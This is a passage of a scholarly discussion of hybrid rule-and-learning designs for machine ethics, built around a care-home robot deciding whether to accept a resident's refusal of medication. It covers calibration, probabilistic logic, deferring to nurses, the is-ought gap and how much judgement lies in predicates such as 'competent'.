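Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026), in *Machina Pauliana*, built a system with almost the same division of labour. It applies a Dutch rule that lets an insolvency practitioner undo a transaction that harmed a bankrupt company's creditors. They wrote the rules by hand, with help from a practitioner and a legal scholar. They turned the vague terms in the law, such as whether the transaction was voluntary, into true-or-false inputs, and a language model supplies their values.

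One prompt extracts the plainer facts, including the dates of the transaction and the bankruptcy. Three others cover the vague terms: whether the transaction was voluntary, whether it harmed the creditors, and whether the parties knew that it would. For each term, the system first retrieves passages that ruled on it from a collection of 846 past judgments. It uses these precedents only to interpret the words of the rule.

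In a test on ten cases, the system handled most requirements reasonably well but struggled with knowledge. Retrieving more judgments had no clear effect on the results. Ten cases are very few, and the question of knowledge takes eight true-or-false inputs while the other two terms take one each, which gives the system more chances to make a mistake. The result is still discouraging for `informed`, which is also about what somebody knew, especially because Dutch law makes the question easier: it is enough that the parties ought to have known.

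A care home could similarly make its own question easier by defining `informed` as true when the resident has said in her own words what may happen if she misses the dose. This definition describes her state of mind less accurately, but two people listening to the same recording would mostly agree on whether it applies, and a network can learn it from their labels.

### How the choice of formal language changes accuracy

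Beiser and Penz (2025), in *Making LLMs Reason?*, tested whether the choice of formal notation matters when a language model translates a description into logic. They used puzzles with invented words. For example, if Wren is a tumpus, each tumpus is a wumpus, and each wumpus is not metallic, is it true that Wren is not metallic? A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, translated each puzzle into a logic program, and a solver worked out the answer.

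The model wrote either in answer set programming or in the format of Pyke, a Python rule engine. Its instructions contained one example translation, and Beiser and Penz varied how much information this example included. The table gives the share of 500 puzzles answered correctly.

| Worked example | Answer set programming | Pyke |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless names (`p1`, `p2`, `p3`) | 42.4% | 41.6% |
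| Names from the puzzle (`tumpus`, `wumpus`) | 70.4% | 75.4% |
| The same, marked as program code | 81.2% | 93.8% |
| The same, with comments quoting the puzzle | 95.6% | 91.0% |

The same model got 72.8% right when it reasoned step by step in English without a solver. Adding the solver therefore lowered accuracy when the notation was badly chosen, but raised it to nearly 100% when the notation was good.

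The meaningless names mainly harmed the content of the programs. In answer set programming, 86% of the translations with such names were valid programs, but only 49.3% of the valid ones gave the right answer, about the rate expected from guessing on true-or-false questions. Names affect a language model because it has learned from text in which they carry meaning, whereas a solver treats `p1` and `tumpus` identically. Calling a predicate `informed` instead of `p3` therefore helps the language model as well as the nurse.

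Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, extended the test to seven language models and four notations. First-order logic (ordinary logic with "all" and "some") in its usual symbols had the highest average score over two sets of puzzles, 65.3%. The same logic in the syntax of NLTK, a Python library, averaged 60.4%, answer set programming 53.9% and Pyke 45.8%. Each average has a standard error of almost three points, so chance could explain the lead of the usual symbols over the NLTK syntax but could hardly explain their lead over Pyke.

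The ranking also changes from model to model. Answer set programming scored 6.8% with a small Llama model but 88.8% with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, where it was the best of the four notations. The gains over plain prompting were largest for small models, and some larger ones scored above 97% on one set of puzzles without any translation. All of these models are now old, and Beiser and Penz expected that stronger ones might make the differences on these puzzles insignificant.

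The models kept confusing the two negations in answer set programming, an error that matters a great deal for R3. The expression `-informed` means that the resident is known not to be informed, while `not informed` means only that the program can't derive that she is. The models wrote lines such as `-not p1(wren)`, which no solver accepts. For the robot, a resident who has misunderstood the warning and one who has said nothing about it are different cases, even though R3 sends a nurse to both, because the nurse would want to correct the first resident's misunderstanding but start by asking the second a question.

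The care robot has an easier translation task than the models in these tests. Those models had to write both the rules and the facts, whereas people have already written the robot's rules, R1 to R3. The robot's language model only has to choose "true", "false" or "unknown" for a few names on a fixed list, and a short program can put the choice into valid syntax. This removes nearly all the formatting errors. However, the robot has to interpret remarks such as "I know, my bones", while the puzzles state every fact outright, as in "Wren is a tumpus".

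### What a cutoff hides

The rules need `informed` to be true or false, but the learned component produces 0.80. The simplest solution is to count any value above a cutoff, usually 0.5, as true.

Suppose a resident has clearly refused a new drug that the pharmacist hasn't entered yet, and the home lets a language model estimate `serious_harm` from the doctor's letter. The learned component reports these confidences:

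- `competent`: 0.9
- `informed`: 0.8
- `serious_harm`: 0.3

With a cutoff of 0.5, the system classifies the resident as competent and informed, and missing the dose as not seriously harmful to her. R1 applies, so the robot accepts her refusal. The proof trace is the same as it would be if all three facts were certain.

If the three facts are independent of each other, the probability that R1 applies and R2 does not is

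0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.504

So the probability that the rules require the robot to accept is only slightly above one half. Each of the three cuts was reasonable by itself, but each left out some chance of error, and together those chances come to almost half.

Even a verdict that is probably right can be the wrong one to act on. Assume for the moment that the resident is certainly competent and informed, so that only `serious_harm` is in doubt. Accepting the refusal then leads to a missed serious harm with probability 0.3, while notifying the nurse leads to a needless notification with probability 0.7. If a missed harm counts *L* times as much as a needless notification, notifying is better when

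0.3 × *L* > 0.7, that is, when *L* > 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3

Few people would think that missing a serious harm is only twice as bad as bothering a nurse unnecessarily. If it is *L* times as bad, the robot should notify the nurse when the probability of serious harm is above 1 / (1 + *L*). The cutoff is 0.1 for *L* = 9 and 0.01 for *L* = 99. The familiar cutoff of 0.5 corresponds to *L* = 1, so a programmer who leaves it at 0.5 is treating both mistakes as equally bad.

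When all three doubts are included again, notifying becomes the better choice at an even lower *L*. The probability that no serious harm threatens but she lacks competence, information or both is now 0.196. If wrongly accepting such a refusal is as bad as a needless notification, the robot should notify when *L* is above 1.03.

Boven and colleagues faced a similar choice when they picked a language model to label past judgments with the vague terms they ruled on. One model found 94% of the relevant rulings, and 80% of those it marked were relevant. The other found 88%, and 93% of those it marked were relevant. They chose the first, partly because missing a relevant judgment is worse for a lawyer than seeing an irrelevant one. In a care home, how much worse one mistake is than the other is a moral question, so *L* belongs in the rule base.

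### How errors add up

Even when the network's confidence in each fact is 0.95, errors accumulate across facts, as they do along an entailment model's chain of inferences. If ten independent facts each have a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that they are all correct is about 60%. For twenty facts, it is about 36%.

The verdict can still be right when some of the facts are wrong. If a competent, informed resident refuses insulin, R2 applies whatever the learned component outputs for `competent` and `informed`. If the same resident refuses a vitamin, the robot reaches the right verdict only if `competent`, `informed` and `serious_harm` are all correct, which happens 86% of the time if each is correct 95% of the time. In the other 14% of cases, the robot sends a needless notification. Under R1 to R3, the robot accepts a refusal in only one of the eight combinations of facts, so a random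 error usually makes it more cautious. If the rules instead had it accept in seven combinations and notify in one, the same errors would lead to missed harms.

The log is more vulnerable because errors stay in it. Suppose the learned component mistakes one accepted dose in twenty for a refusal, perhaps because the resident grumbles as she swallows it. After she has accepted 30 doses of the same drug, there is a 79% chance that the log contains at least one false refusal, which is enough to make `repeated_refusal` true. Requiring three refusals within a week, as the home might do for other reasons, would remove most of these false alarms.

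The assumption of independence can also be wrong, which can make the true probability higher or lower than the calculated one. A resident with dementia is less likely to be competent and also less likely to have understood the warning, so the two facts tend to be true or false together. The learned component's errors are related as well, since one bad microphone makes every predicate unreliable. With the confidences from the example and no assumption about how the three facts are related, the probability that accepting is correct could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7, not just 0.504.

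### Calibration

All these calculations assume that the learned component is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that the facts to which it gives a confidence of 0.8 are true about 80% of the time. Developers can test this by collecting, say, 200 conversations for which the component reported about 0.8 for `informed` and having a nurse check in each case whether the resident had understood. If only 120 had, the component is overconfident, and the true figure is 0.6. The probability that accepting is correct then falls from 0.504 to 0.378, so accepting would more likely be wrong than right.

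The usual correction is *temperature scaling*. Developers divide every score by a number *T* before turning it into a confidence, and choose the *T* that makes the confidences best fit the known cases. With *T* = 2, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75, and 0.5 stays the same. The correction doesn't change which facts the component gets right or their order from most to least certain.

How well calibrated a language model is depends on the model and on how developers obtain its confidence score. Boven and colleagues list poor calibration among the general weaknesses of language models. *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) cites a study by Lin and others in which GPT-3, an older model, learned to state its confidence in words and was well calibrated, even on questions unlike those in its training. A care home can't rely on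 either result and would have to measure the calibration of its own system.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a component useful. If 80% of residents understand the warning, a program that reports 0.8 for everybody is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the residents who understand from those who don't. Calibration is also an average, so a component that is well calibrated for the home as a whole may be overconfident about the two residents who have had strokes and speak indistinctly. The test would hardly show this because there are so few of them.

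### Probabilistic logic

Instead of cutting each confidence off, the system can pass it on to the rules. *DeepProbLog* (2018) introduced a logic programming language for this purpose. It extends ProbLog, in which each fact can have a probability, by letting a neural network supply the probability. In the notation of *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), a line for `informed` would be

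```
nn(m_informed, [Recording]) :: informed(Recording).
```

Here `m_informed` is the name of the network. To determine whether the resident in a recording is informed, the program runs the network on the recording and uses the output as the probability of that fact. *NeurASP* (2023) does the same for answer set programming, the language used for the program versions of R1 to R3. *DeonticBench* (2026) lists such systems as one common way to combine learning and logic, alongside the translate-then-solve method that Beiser and Penz tested.

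The calculation goes through every *possible world*, meaning every combination of true and false facts. *Declarative Design of Neural Predicates in Neuro-Symbolic Systems* (2024) gives the formulas. The probability of a world is the product of *p* for each fact that is true in it and 1 − *p* for each fact that is false. The probability of a conclusion is the sum over all worlds in which it follows. For the refused dose, there are eight worlds:

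| `competent` | `informed` | `serious_harm` | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | 0.504 | accept |
| true | true | true | 0.216 | notify |
| true | false | false | 0.126 | notify |
| true | false | true | 0.054 | notify |
| false | true | false | 0.056 | notify |
| false | true | true | 0.024 | notify |
| false | false | false | 0.014 | notify |
| false | false | true | 0.006 | notify |

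The seven worlds in which the robot should notify the nurse have a total probability of 0.496. The program returns both numbers, and a rule about consequences, such as the one with *L*, determines the decision. A nurse can see in the trace how much each world contributes.

Real systems don't list the worlds one by one, because there would soon be too many. They also let developers train the networks through the rules. If a network's output led to the wrong verdict, the training procedure can pass the error back through the logic and adjust the weights, so nobody has to label each predicate. Training on verdicts alone would be risky here, because R1 treats `competent` and `informed` in exactly the same way. The two networks could end up with their predicates swapped, and every verdict would still be right. The trace shown to the nurse would then describe a confused resident as competent but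 uninformed. Labeling the predicates as well as the verdicts prevents this.

### Asking a question

A robot that isn't sure whether somebody has understood a warning can ask, as a person usually would. *Practical Challenges* gives the example of a home robot whose owner smokes. The robot could check that the owner knows the dangers and, if so, never intervene again.

Asking about every uncertain fact would tire the resident. The robot can run the rules with each such fact set to true and then to false, as Gann and Gertz's system does with missing information, and ask only if the verdict changes.

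When several facts could change the verdict, some are more useful to ask about than others. In the example, an answer that settles `informed` in her favour raises the probability that accepting is correct from 0.504 to 0.63. If the pharmacist says that missing the dose would do no serious harm, the probability rises to 0.72, and the opposite answer settles the verdict in favour of notifying. The robot should therefore contact the pharmacist first, which also spares the resident a question.

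The wording of the question also matters. "You do understand, don't you?" is likely to get a yes from almost anybody, and the learned component would then assign high confidence to `informed`. "What might happen if you leave it out?" is harder to answer out of politeness alone. A resident may also find it insulting to be tested every morning, so the home could let the robot store `informed` for a month after a good answer, as long as the prescription stays the same.

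### Deferring to a person

If a question doesn't help, or the resident has already gone back to sleep, the robot can leave the decision to somebody else. To do that, it has to detect that it has too little information to decide.

Li and colleagues' system runs the language model twice on the same source and withholds its answer if the two runs lead to different results. This catches intermittent errors, such as a number misread in only one run, but not errors the model makes every time. If a model always counts a polite nod as understanding, more runs will only repeat the mistake. Li and colleagues prove that if a model tends towards the same wrong answer on some share of the questions, the rate of wrong answers approaches that share as the number of votes grows, however reliable the model is on the rest.

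A further check compares the extracted facts with the source text. In a test on contracts, this check removed a quarter of a DeepSeek model's wrong answers that the vote had not caught, but it also withheld more answers overall. The checker was itself a language model, which can have the same bias as the model it checks. To check its interpretation of the nod, the robot would need other evidence, such as the resident's own words.

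The downside of withholding answers depends on what happens to the withheld cases. In a test on medical calculations, Li and colleagues counted every withheld answer as an error. When they then let each language model answer its withheld questions without checks, overall accuracy rose by 13.9 percentage points for one model and 4.9 for another. In a care home, the withheld cases go to a nurse, who is a much better fallback than an unchecked model but has other work.

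R3 already defers to the nurse when the facts are in doubt, so the robot doesn't need an extra action. But the robot should tell the nurse why it is calling, because a nurse who hears the same beep every time will soon treat every call alike. The nurse should come at once if the patient has refused her insulin, but can probably wait until the end of the round if the robot couldn't tell whether she understood.

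#### Rules that respond to uncertainty

Atf and Lewis wrote the policy for doubtful cases as rules in Prolog. Their system assigns each answer from a language model a tag for low, medium or high uncertainty, and three lines of code determine the response:

```
action(low, respond_confidently).
action(medium, respond_with_caution).
action(high, defer_to_human).
```

Each tag also comes with a one-sentence explanation for the user. Atf and Lewis prefer tags to numbers because people often misunderstand probabilities. They also connect the responses to virtues such as honesty and responsibility. A home could change its policy by editing one line.

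The tag is the weak part. In the full design, the language model answers each question five times, and a program checks how much the answers differ, how probable their words are, and whether they contain hedges such as "might". In the test, the model answered only once and the program searched for keywords. Atf and Lewis wrote 20 medical and legal prompts, of which six should have been tagged "low", eight "medium" and six "high". The program tagged 50% of them correctly, compared with the 40% it would have got by tagging everything "medium".

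The engine found an action for every prompt. Atf and Lewis count this as a success, but it was almost guaranteed with three rules for three tags. They also found that the system warned the user and recommended an expert for 25% of the prompts about men and none of those about women. The gap disappeared when they replaced age and sex with a placeholder. With 20 prompts, the gap may be due to one or two answers. The Prolog lines never mention sex, so reading them would not have revealed it.

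Keywords measure how cautious a text sounds, and a careful answer to an easy question can be full of hedges. The rules also ignore what is at stake. For the care robot, "medium" uncertainty might be good enough to accept the refusal of a vitamin but not of a heart drug, so the rule needs a second condition:

```
notify_nurse :- refuses, uncertainty(medium), not harmless_to_miss.
```

With the rule written this way, a missing entry from the pharmacist leads to a call. Developers could keep the readable rules but derive the tags from calibrated confidences instead of keywords, for instance by assigning "high" to anything between 0.2 and 0.8. Atf and Lewis cite a study by Kamath, Jia and Liang that trained a separate model to decide when a question-answering system should answer. The system could then answer 56% of questions from unfamiliar sources while keeping its accuracy at 80%, which would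 still leave a nurse to handle the other 44%.

### Sweeney's ethics calculator

A rule base can be very detailed and still have no connection to any situation. One example is the unfinished program that Sweeney described in early 2024 in *Update on Developing an Ethics Calculator*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI safety. He hopes the program will one day keep an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system as capable as people in most fields, from acting unethically.

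The program calculates how much value each possible decision would create or destroy. Sweeney lists 55 kinds of value change, such as someone dying, errors of thought and helping others, and marks each as a "build" or a "destruction". More complicated acts are combinations of these. Arson, for example, most likely includes damaging property, going against one's conscience, setting a bad example and violating the right to property. Depending on the fire, it may also include eight others, such as a person's death or an animal's pain.

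Each value change has an equation for its weight, though some of the equations are still placeholders. Sweeney's examples of the parameters they need include people's ages and self-esteem levels, how much danger someone was in, and how much she was to blame for being in it. The program reads the parameters from a file that a person has prepared. Sweeney suggests that neural networks could later estimate some of them, with training that starts from tables of values for different scenarios.

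One commenter objected that the code was "just a bunch of hard-coded suggestively-named variables" with nothing to connect them to reality, and thought it would be better to work on an AI whose moral reasoning is connected to reality from the start. Sweeney replied that he wasn't sure what the objection meant. He expected that the first AGIs would not be able to work out a consistent system of ethics on their own, so giving them one that a person had already worked out could save a lot of trouble. In his view, the AGI could then connect the calculator to its own model of the world, and even derive it again as its abilities grew.

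Sweeney's reply has some merit. People can test a set of rules for consistency before anyone builds the perception component, and he wants to run his calculator on many scenarios to find inconsistencies. R1 to R3 also came before the learned component. But his reply leaves the commenter's problem to a machine that doesn't exist yet. The program would give the same results if someone renamed `self_esteem` to `p17`, and it would report no error if a network filled it with an unrelated number, such as the resident's shoe size.

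The plan to train networks on tables doesn't quite solve this. For `informed`, a nurse can check with the resident afterwards whether the network was right. For a percentage of blame, the tables would contain the judgements of whoever wrote them, and the network would extend those judgements to new cases. People could check the results only against more judgements. This also leaves open whether blame is a fact that a network can detect at all.

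Having many inputs makes an error more likely. If a network were right 95% of the time about each of the twelve value changes that arson may involve, and its errors were independent, it would get all twelve right only 54% of the time. Each change also needs its own parameters, which can be wrong too. Sweeney could gauge the problem without a neural network by giving two people the same ten cases and comparing the numbers they enter.

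## Which questions the learned component may answer

In the hybrid design, the learned component answers only factual questions, such as whether a person refused. People decide moral questions, such as whether the robot may override that refusal, and write the answers into the rule base. Whether someone is 40% to blame for a fire is also a moral question, because the answer depends on what he should have done.

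Some questions about morality are questions of fact. A survey can show whether most residents mind when a robot reports their refusals, and a network could learn to predict the answer. Whether the robot ought to report them is a separate question, because people's reactions to an action don't always match whether it is right.

### From "is" to "ought"

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, use the is-ought gap to defend this division. In the version they adopt, no valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a normative conclusion. A normative statement, such as "lying is unethical", evaluates something or prescribes an action. "Many people find deception unethical" is non-normative, even though it mentions ethics, because it only reports an opinion.

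They call the attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is" the *naturalistic fallacy*. According to PhilPapers' short guide to the literature, *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, G. E. Moore coined the phrase, and philosophers have also used it for attempts to define moral concepts in natural terms. Dodd and Stern-Gillet (1995) want to distinguish the naturalistic fallacy from the is-ought gap, but only the faulty inference from "is" to "ought" matters for the care robot.

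If carers in a home routinely talk residents out of their refusals, a network trained on recordings of their work will learn to do the same, even though the recordings are not evidence that carers should do this. Kim and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and repeated their racist remarks until Microsoft shut it down.

An extra premise such as "machines ought to have our values" would make the inference valid, but that premise is normative, and the recordings can't justify it. Choosing better people to learn from doesn't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues cite research on unconscious influences, such as favouritism toward one's own group, that lead people to act against their own moral beliefs. They also cite studies in which professional ethicists were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as everybody else. Developers would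 first need moral principles from another source to decide whose judgements belong in the training data.

This argument shows that somebody has to supply a moral premise, but not that a committee will supply a good one. The people who wrote R1 to R3 have unconscious biases too, though others can read their rules and object to them.

### Action plans and test propositions

Some earlier hybrids let a machine learn norms by observing people, within limits set by written rules. Kim and colleagues object that the is-ought problem still applies to any norms the machine learns within those limits. Their own method uses learning only to establish facts.

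The method starts with an *action plan*, a rule of the form "if the facts are such-and-such, do A". The if-part gives the agent's reasons. The agent is whoever makes the decision, which for a self-driving vehicle is the designer of the software. An ethical principle then turns the plan into a *test proposition*, a statement that must be true if the plan is ethical. Whether that statement is true depends on facts about the world, which machine learning may help to establish.

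Kim and colleagues use three principles. The *generalization principle* resembles the universal-law test in Singh's program: an agent must be able to believe that her reasons would still apply if everyone who had them acted as she does. One example is about ambulances:

```
C(a):   a's ambulance can reach its destination sooner with siren and lights
A(a):   a directs the ambulance to use siren and lights
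Plan:   C(a) ⇒a A(a)
```

The arrow ⇒a means that agent a regards C(a) as justifying A(a). The plan passes if the following is true:

```
◇a P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒x A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )
```

◇a stands for "a can rationally believe that", P for "it is physically possible that", and ∀x for "for every agent x". So the designer must be able to believe that everybody could adopt this plan while her own reason still applied and she acted on it. The principle therefore yields the test proposition that siren and lights would still save time if all ambulances used them on all trips, even to the garage. Whether this is true depends on how drivers would behave. If evidence showed that most of them would then ignore the siren and lights, the proposition would be false and the plan unethical.

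The designer could repair the plan by adding a second reason, such as a risk to a patient's life. Sirens would then stay rare, drivers would keep pulling over, and the plan would pass. But if designers can add any condition they like, they can also cheat, as the liar did by putting his own name into his maxim. Kim and colleagues therefore require the most general set of conditions that the agent takes as justifying the action. A man who steals a wristwatch because he wants it and can get away with it has to test a plan that covers anything on display in a shop. This requirement is hard to enforce for software, because a program's list of conditions doesn't show which ones anyone regards as a justification.

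The factual half of the test can be difficult too. No city has ambulances that use their sirens on every trip, so a network would have no examples to learn from. For the wristwatch example, Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners how they would react if theft were widespread and collecting their answers. That probably works for theft, where the answer is fairly obvious, but drivers may not know how they would react to sirens if ambulances always used them.

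#### Utility and autonomy

The *utility principle* requires that no other available action that passes the other two tests would produce more expected utility for everyone affected. In some places, drivers think it wrong to pull out into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, while in others they expect it and make room. Where nobody expects it, pulling out could cause a crash, so waiting has higher expected utility and the plan to pull out fails the test. A learned model of local habits could supply these facts. The drivers' opinions are evidence of what they will do, but don't by themselves settle whether pulling out is right.

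The comparison also needs a figure for how much worse a crash is than a few minutes' wait. Kim and colleagues define utility as what the agent is rationally committed to valuing, regardless of what people in general value. Using a network trained on people's preferences to supply that figure would therefore mean inferring an "ought" from an "is".

The *autonomy principle* forbids a plan that interferes with another person's ethical plan without that person's informed consent. Two plans are compatible if both actions can happen, or if the reasons for them can't both apply. Suppose a man steps into the road to catch a bus, and a woman he doesn't know drags him out of the path of a car he hasn't noticed. He can't cross while she holds him back, but he planned to cross only if no car was coming, and she planned to stop him only if one was. Those reasons can't both apply, so the plans are compatible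 and she hasn't violated his autonomy.

This test could catch a robot hiding a tablet in the resident's yoghurt, which R1 to R3 allow. Suppose the robot plans to hide any refused tablet that it would do her serious harm to miss. If she plans to leave out tablets that make her dizzy, both plans can apply to the same tablet. She can't both swallow it and leave it out, so the robot's plan fails. If she plans to leave out only tablets that make her dizzy and that she can safely miss, the two plans don't conflict. The robot is then in the same position as the stranger at the roadside, and its plan passes. It would probably still fail the generalization test, since residents would stop eating yoghurt if all carers hid tablets in it. What each resident intends is a matter of fact, so the learned component may report it, although its only evidence might be a remark about dizziness.

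One of the examples includes a value judgement in the part that is supposed to be factual. A pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car follows close behind. Kim and colleagues conclude that braking doesn't violate the second driver's autonomy, because the first driver can rationally believe that it won't cause an injury, even if avoiding one is improbable. They conclude that not braking violates the pedestrian's autonomy, because the first driver can't rationally believe that the pedestrian will escape. But the pedestrian's escape is also only improbable, since he might jump clear. The verdict depends on how unlikely an outcome can be before it is irrational to believe it will happen. Traffic data could provide the probability of each outcome, but someone has to choose the cutoff.

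Under this method, the part of a system that makes ethical decisions has to consist of rules, because the principles can only be used to test a plan whose reasons are explicit. The running program doesn't need to include the test propositions. A care home could test its rules once before the robot goes into service, and again when the relevant facts change. Kim and colleagues think software could also generate the propositions automatically, though less easily for utility than for the other two principles. They don't try to convince readers of the Kantian tradition behind their principles, and a home whose managers and ethicists disagree about moral theory would have to resolve that disagreement before using the method.

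### Several moral theories in one program

Song and Yeung, in *A pluralist hybrid model for moral AIs*, divide the work in much the same way but don't choose a theory. The deterministic part of their proposed system contains several moral rules and treats them as equally justified. The learned part takes in what the machine perceives and what people tell it, and calculates the values that the rules require.

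They prefer this to a purely top-down system because such a system has to commit to one moral theory, although no theory has convincingly defeated the others. It also assumes that people can write morality down as principles, which particularists deny. Even if people can, applying the principles may be impractical, since maximizing utility requires knowing the probability and value of every outcome. A purely bottom-up system avoids these problems, but it is opaque and can pick up ordinary people's prejudices. It may also fail on a new case with a morally relevant feature that was missing from its training data.

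Song and Yeung also criticize an earlier hybrid by Anderson and Anderson, in which machine learning sets the priorities among Ross's prima facie duties. That system still depends on Ross's theory being right, and they argue that the learned priorities may be hidden and prejudiced. In their own model, the network supplies numbers for the rules and never ranks duties.

Different moral rules need different information:

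| Moral rule | What the learned part has to supply |
|---|---|
| Maximize expected utility | every possible outcome, its probability, and its value on a common scale |
| Choose an action whose expected outcomes are all good enough | whether each outcome reaches a set threshold |
| Choose the action with the least bad worst outcome (*maximin*) | a ranking of the worst outcomes |
| Treat doing harm as worse than allowing it | whether the action does harm or allows it |

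The program applies a rule in a given context if and only if all the information the rule needs is available, or is easy to get and calculate. Sometimes two rules apply and agree. Suppose pushing a man off a footbridge might stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. A rule against doing harm forbids the push. Maximin also forbids it, because six people die if the push doesn't stop the trolley and only five die if nobody pushes.

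Two rules can conflict when a resident refuses a vitamin. Accepting the refusal could at worst harm the resident's health, while notifying the nurse could at worst cause some annoyance and a wasted trip, so maximin favours notifying. A rule that nobody may go behind the back of a competent, informed adult favours accepting. The robot has the information to apply both rules, so it has no verdict. Song and Yeung admit that such conflicts will remain. They expect few, because the information needed to maximize utility will rarely be available and the more moderate theories usually agree, but they call this speculation.

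They also discuss an autonomous weapon that has enough information to maximize utility and so sacrifices a few civilians to save a larger group of soldiers. They reply that a system with a single theory is just as risky, and that the calculation would seldom be feasible in a war. Neither reply answers the more basic objection that ease of calculation is no moral reason to follow a rule. For example, a household that bought a better sensor could find that its robot had switched moral theories. And a neural network produces a number for any input, so unless the designers also set a standard of accuracy, the information for every rule would always count as available.

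The parameters are another weak point, because some of them involve value judgments. A network can estimate the probability that a missed dose will cause a fall. But how bad a fall is compared with a week of dizziness depends partly on what makes a life go well. If the network also set that value, the system would rely on an ethical judgment that nobody had written down.

Some opacity therefore remains, and Song and Yeung accept it in exchange for estimating the parameters well. A nurse could see which moral rule the robot applied and what value each parameter had, but not how the network arrived at the value. She would still learn more than she would from a bare yes or no or a single number. Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) say that most approaches produce only such answers, which they think leave out context and theory that accountability requires. Song and Yeung offer their model as a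 tentative recommendation that others still have to test. They also say that people with different ethical positions should take part in the design, because they may disagree about which procedure a machine should follow.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Both designs assume that the learned component can state the facts without judging them. Many moral words make this difficult because they describe and judge at once. Philosophers call "right" and "bad" *thin* terms because they evaluate an action and say little else about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts such terms with *thick* ones like "cruel", "selfish" and "tactful". Someone who calls a carer cruel describes her, roughly, as causing suffering without caring about it, and also condemns her.

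"Harm", "consent" and "competent" raise similar problems. A surgeon's cut damages tissue, but most people wouldn't say it harms a patient who needs the operation. If a resident says yes because the robot has offered the dose six times, whether she has consented depends on how much pressure is acceptable.

Philippa Foot used the word "rude" to argue against the is-ought gap. If a man causes offence by showing disrespect, it seems to follow that he was rude, so a criticism seems to follow from a mere description. Defenders of the gap reply that the argument relies on a hidden premise that such behaviour is bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016) discusses her argument alongside John McDowell's "disentangling" argument. McDowell doubted that anyone could apply a thick term such as "cruel" to new cases without understanding the evaluation behind it. If he is right, no list of observable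 features will match the term exactly, and a network could learn to use it as people do only by absorbing their evaluations from the labels.

#### How much judgement there is in "competent"

For the care robot, `competent` is the most important of these words, because a resident who doesn't count as competent loses her say. Under the law in England and Wales, someone with a mental impairment lacks capacity for a decision if the impairment prevents her from understanding the relevant information, retaining it, using or weighing it, or communicating her decision. In *Unreasonable reasons*, Banner (2012) argues that nobody can judge from observation alone whether a person can use or weigh the information.

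In Banner's example, a man waiting at traffic lights hears that a lorry is about to run the red light, and he steps out in front of it. An observer who can't see into his mind still concludes that he didn't use the information, because he didn't respond to it as he should have. Doctors reason in a similar way about harder cases. Banner discusses a patient with severe anorexia who refuses tube feeding, and a patient with chronic depression who refuses surgery for a tumour because she doesn't mind whether she lives. Both can explain the treatment and what will happen without it, but the clinicians who described these cases were still reluctant to call either patient competent.

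This "ought" is a standard for how information should bear on a decision. Banner doesn't regard it as a moral one, and she doesn't think a patient has to choose what the doctor would choose. Even so, a network that outputs `competent` has applied some version of this standard.

Many writers also make a patient's competence depend on the stakes of the decision. Berens and Kim (2022) reviewed 41 publications on the subject in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* In 22 of them, a patient needs more ability to count as competent when the decision is riskier. In another 12, higher risk requires only stronger evidence that she is competent, and the remaining seven endorse neither view. Critics of a rising threshold object that it lets doctors impose their own values and could make a patient competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it.

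The care home doesn't need a rising threshold, because R2 already deals with refusals that would lead to serious harm. But clinicians widely use one, according to Berens and Kim, so a network trained on their judgements would probably learn it. Suppose a resident refuses a drug whose omission carries a moderate risk, below what the home counts as `serious_harm`. The network might report that she is not competent partly because of that risk, and R3 would send a nurse, even though the rule writers had decided that competent residents may refuse such drugs without a call. The proof trace would list her supposed incompetence as the reason but wouldn't show that the risk had played a part. The view that higher risk calls only for stronger evidence is easier to accommodate, because people can write it into the rule base as a higher confidence cutoff.

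### Facts and judgements in training labels

People may even label plain facts differently when they know that a judgement depends on them. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four sets of rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for an online forum. Each set prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each set, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty people recorded which of the three features each item had, without seeing the rules, and the researchers counted any item with at least one as a violation. Another twenty saw the rules and judged directly whether each item broke them.

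Answers to the factual questions indicated more violations than direct judgements did in all four settings, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average difference was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. A difference remained when the researchers told the people answering factual questions what the clothes, meals, dogs or comments had to be suitable for. Models trained on the factual labels also found too many violations. Using these labels reduced accuracy about as much as training on 50% to 95% fewer direct judgements would have.

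Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could hurt somebody. They conclude that normative judgement "cannot be neatly decomposed into factual prediction and rule application", but the hybrid design tries to split it in this way.

The finding is a serious problem for the design if the robot is meant to reach the verdicts that people would reach. If the robot is meant to apply a written rule correctly, it is less clear which group made the mistake, since a dog that most people call large does break a rule against large dogs. Giving people the benefit of the doubt is also a moral policy, which a home could write into the rule base as a cutoff. The cutoff would correct a general difference in strictness, but not disagreements about particular cases.

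The finding still matters for how a home collects its labels. Staff who mark recordings as "confused" or "not confused" may use "confused" too freely if they don't know that the label can take away a resident's say. If they do know, they may be more careful, but their labels will then contain part of the moral judgement that the rules were supposed to make.

### Reducing the judgement in a predicate

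One option is to define the predicate by observable signs, as the home could do for `informed`. It could count a resident as competent if she can name the drug, explain what it is for, and give the same answer ten minutes later. Banner notes that one widely used structured interview for capacity, which measures such abilities, produces high agreement. But she adds that clinicians often reach different conclusions with such tools than without them.

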